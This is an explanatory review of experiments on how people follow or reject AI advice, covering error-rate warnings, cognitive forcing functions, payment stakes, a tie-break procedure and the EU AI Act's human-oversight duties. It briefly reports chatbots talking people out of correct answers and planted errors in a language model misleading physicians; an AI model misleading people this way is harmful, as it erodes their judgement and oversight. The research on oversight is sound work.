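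Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested both an accurate error rate and a general warning, which is easier to write. Participants played doctors diagnosing a fictitious disease from images of dark and light cells. They only had to judge which colour was more common, and they had to pass a practice test first. An AI then labelled 60 images for them, 50 of them correctly. The 10 it got wrong all had the same 60–40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

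In the first experiment, the researchers told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. In the second and third experiments, every participant read that AI can help reduce human error, and some also read that it is not infallible and can be biased. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but had no AI.

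| Experiment | What participants read about errors | Wrong on images the AI mislabelled | Wrong on similar images after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198) | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| | Nothing | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 (243) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
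| | General warning, but no AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy rate, but their evidence for this is thin. Students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those who read nothing, though only in the second half of the session with the AI. Those who read "80% correct" did not make significantly fewer errors than those who read nothing. But choosing between the wordings depends on comparing the two informed groups, and they didn't differ significantly. Kim and Song's earlier experiments, which Vicente and Matute review, also found no difference between the wordings, though either figure made people less willing to accept an AI's suggestions than no figure at all.

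The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment, but the same warning had almost no benefit in the third while the AI was on. Participants who had read it were wrong on 32% of the mislabelled images, eight times the rate of people working alone. The warning may have helped once the AI was off, because the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than the group that had never had AI, and the warned group didn't. But again, the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

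The AI also did net harm in the third experiment. The published error rates imply that people working alone classified about 97% of the first 60 images correctly, and people with the AI about 94%, with or without the warning. The break-even formula predicts this result when an AI that is right 83% of the time advises people who hardly need help. Vicente and Matute defend their choice of an easy task by arguing that employers also introduce AI to save time or money in work that people already do well.

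People can know roughly how often an AI is wrong and still fail to reject its wrong answers. In the first experiment, students who weren't told the AI's error rate estimated it at 22% on average. That was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, but these students made the most errors. In the third experiment, more than four in five participants with AI said they had noticed mistakes. The warned group estimated an error rate of 20%, and the unwarned group estimated 19%.

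People who were warned did no worse on images the AI had labelled correctly, but the task was too easy to show whether they had learned to tell good advice from bad. Someone who became suspicious of every label and looked at the cells instead would have got nearly all the images right anyway. In a harder task, general suspicion would also lead people to reject some of the AI's correct answers. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

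### Four kinds of disclosure

A notice that an AI can err is the same beside every answer, so people can't use it to decide which answers to reject. It can lead them to accept less advice or to check more, but only checking makes them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An overall error rate is also the same for every answer, but people can use it to judge whether the AI is generally more or less accurate than they are. With an error rate for each type of question, they can follow the AI on some types and not on others. A flag on particular answers can help them separate right answers from wrong ones within a type, if it appears mainly on the wrong ones.

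An invented case shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose a person would get 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions right alone, and an AI would get 80 right. The AI is right on 90% of the 60 questions about one subject and 65% of the 40 about another. The person is equally good at both subjects, and their errors are independent of the AI's. The table assumes that the person makes the best use of everything except the general notice, which only makes them warier.

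| What the person learns | What the person does when the AI disagrees | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepts half of its answers | 77.5 |
| The AI can make mistakes | Accepts 30% of its answers | 76.5 |
| The AI is right 80% of the time | Accepts all its answers | 80 |
| It is right 90% of the time on one subject and 65% on the other | Accepts all its answers on the first subject and none on the second | 84 |
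| A flag marks half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones | Accepts all unflagged answers and no flagged ones | 85.5 |

The general notice lowers the score here because the AI is more accurate than the person, so wariness loses more correct answers than it gains. If the AI were right only 65% of the time on both subjects, the same notice would raise the score from 70 to 72, still below the 75 the person would get alone. The flag's value depends on which answers it marks. If 18 flags fell at random, the person would get about 79 right, slightly fewer than by ignoring them. Confidence shown with each answer often separates right answers from wrong ones much less well than this flag does.

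Real people also fall short of the best response. The person in the third row should accept every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time, but people who overrate their own judgement won't. In the game-show experiment, participants with the 60% AI were about 60% confident in their own guesses but right only 37% of the time, so telling them the AI's accuracy would have helped more if they had also known their own.

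### When disclosure changes the adviser

When human advisers disclose a conflict of interest, their advice can get worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in jars they could see only from a distance, with advice from others who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, others when it was high. Advisers who were paid more for high estimates inflated their advice even further when they had to disclose that incentive. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough, and made larger errors than people who weren't told about the conflict.

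Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who disclosed a conflict exaggerated both because they felt free to after giving fair warning and because they wanted to offset the discount they expected. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of a conflict trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid having one, and so gave better advice.

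Unlike an adviser with a conflict of interest, an AI whose error rate appears on the screen has no motive to exaggerate, and most people can ignore it without fear of giving offence. People's tendency to discount bad advice too little is more likely to carry over to AI, since the game-show participants kept switching to an AI they knew was nearly useless. A company that sells a product through its chatbot is more like the conflicted adviser, because the company can change what the chatbot recommends after adding a disclosure.

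### Answering before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a procedure that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three, in which people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to ask for it. These people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation from the start. They also liked the system less, and those who enjoy demanding thought were the main ones to benefit.

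Answering first can also make people reject good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared answering before and after seeing an AI's advice among veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Radiologists who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. On this evidence, answering first works much like a general warning, lowering acceptance of all advice without making people better at judging it.

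Answering first does not reliably prevent harm either. The game-show participants had already answered when they saw the AI's guesses, and so had the people in Jones and colleagues' study whom chatbots talked out of correct answers. But answering first does preserve a judgement that people might otherwise never make, such as the "I don't know" that nearly disappeared in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments.

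Other procedures give people time instead of asking them to answer first. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) cites work by Swaroop and colleagues (2024) suggesting that people who rely too much on an AI when short of time might do better if something slowed them down.

### Raising the stakes

People might also judge advice more carefully if mistakes cost them something. Haduong and Smith asked 302 people to decide whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their mind. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules:

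- a bonus of 50 cents for every correct answer
- the same bonus, and a loss of 80 cents for every wrong answer
- the 50-cent bonus only if the correct answer came within 30 seconds

The penalty raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30. People took more care, spending 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their final accuracy hardly changed. When the AI gave no explanation, or one written by ChatGPT, the penalty if anything made people slightly worse at sticking to a correct answer that the AI contradicted. When the AI instead highlighted the words behind its verdict, the penalty made people somewhat more likely to accept correct advice and no more likely to accept wrong advice.

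The time limit hurt more than the penalty helped. It lowered accuracy and made people worse at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. They also rushed more than they needed to, taking about 20 seconds per review when they had 30. One participant described going along with the AI on the timed reviews.

The task probably explains why extra care didn't help. People are right about 55% of the time when they try to spot fake hotel reviews, barely better than chance, so thinking longer gives them little basis for rejecting the AI's advice. Haduong and Smith acknowledge that stakes might matter more on tasks people can do well. Payment did help participants in the film experiments, who could decline to answer or perhaps look the answer up, and it may have helped the puzzle-solvers studied by Shaw and Nave, who could check the arithmetic. Higher stakes can help people catch errors,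 but only if they already have a way to do so.

### Letting a second person settle disagreements

All these measures leave one person to decide whether the AI is right. Berger and colleagues propose a tie-break procedure that removes that task. One person and the AI judge the same case separately, without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

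For yes-or-no questions, the formula for advice also covers this procedure. Suppose both people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability q, and all three err independently. When the first person is wrong and the AI is right, the second person rescues the answer with probability h. When the first person is right and the AI is wrong, the second person spoils it with probability 1−h. The change in accuracy, compared with one person alone, is therefore

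(1−h)q × h − h(1−q) × (1−h) = h(1−h)(2q−1)

The gain from the tie-break procedure is above zero whenever the AI is right more than half the time, however accurate the people are. At the acceptance rates in the pooled data, an expert who is right 95% of the time gains from an AI's advice only if the AI is right at least 92% of the time. In theory, two such experts using the tie-break procedure could gain from an AI that is right 60% of the time, but only by about one percentage point.

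#### Results in ten datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on the ten datasets they had used to study direct advice. It was more accurate than direct advice on all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. In the pooled data, the advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The share of cases in which the second person had to step in ranged from 22% for book reviews to 49% for hotel reviews.

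| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct advice: person accepts an AI answer that contradicts their own | 34% | 20% |
| Tie-break: second person sides with the AI against the first | 71% | 53% |
| Accuracy of tie-break compared with direct advice | +10.4 points | −11.9 points |
| Accuracy of tie-break compared with one person alone | +15.9 points | −17.2 points |

The advantage comes from good advice that people would otherwise reject. Someone who has already chosen an answer tends to defend it. The second person has no earlier answer to defend and sides with the AI twice as often when it is right, but also far more often when it is wrong. The procedure therefore does more harm than direct advice when the AI is wrong, but gives better results overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

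Errors in the data were correlated, although the formula assumes they are independent. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person was right only 47% of the time, well below people's usual accuracy, because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too. This raises the break-even accuracy, which is how often the AI must be right for the procedure to match one person alone. If the gains and losses in the table stayed the same, it would be about 52%, compared with 49% for direct advice. Calculating from the acceptance rates gives 62% and 57%. By either method, the procedure protects people from a bad AI slightly less well than direct advice does, and its main advantage is that people gain more from a good one.

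#### Who should break the tie?

The procedure's benefit depends heavily on who the second person is. In the five datasets that allowed it, Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by their unaided accuracy. When a strong performer broke the tie, the procedure raised weak performers' accuracy by 17 points and strong performers' by 5.6 points, compared with direct advice. When a weak performer broke the tie, all three groups did slightly worse than with direct advice. The researchers suggest that a hospital could have junior doctors make the first judgement and call on senior doctors only for disagreements.

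The tie-break procedure was usually still more accurate when the AI's advice came with some form of explanation. It did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from the hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and a second opinion was close to chance.

Part of the advantage comes from using more human judgement, since direct advice involves one person and the tie-break procedure sometimes involves two. Berger and colleagues also constructed the procedure's results by combining answers that different people had given alone in earlier experiments. A real second reader would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, and might look harder at the case or try to guess which answer was the AI's. The procedure suits organisations that can call on another qualified person, but usually not someone asking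 a chatbot about a symptom at midnight.

### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight to catch errors in systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in surgical robots. According to Vicente and Matute, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and overrule their output, and stay aware of automation bias.

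These duties don't yet apply because an amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules for uses such as recruitment and exam scoring now take effect on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers can follow to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a legal commentary, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment mainly delayed the Act's demands on high-risk systems, which Raposo considers excessive, and left them largely unchanged.

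The experiments suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the warning covered almost exactly what the Act requires overseers to know about an AI's fallibility. Participants still accepted nearly a third of the AI's wrong labels on a task they could do almost perfectly alone. Employers could provide much more training than a notice at the start of a 13-minute online task, and that might help more. But planted errors in a language model's advice misled physicians even after a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws don't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. The Act also requires that overseers be able to overrule the AI, but this doesn't guarantee protection either, since participants in all three of their experiments could do so on every image.
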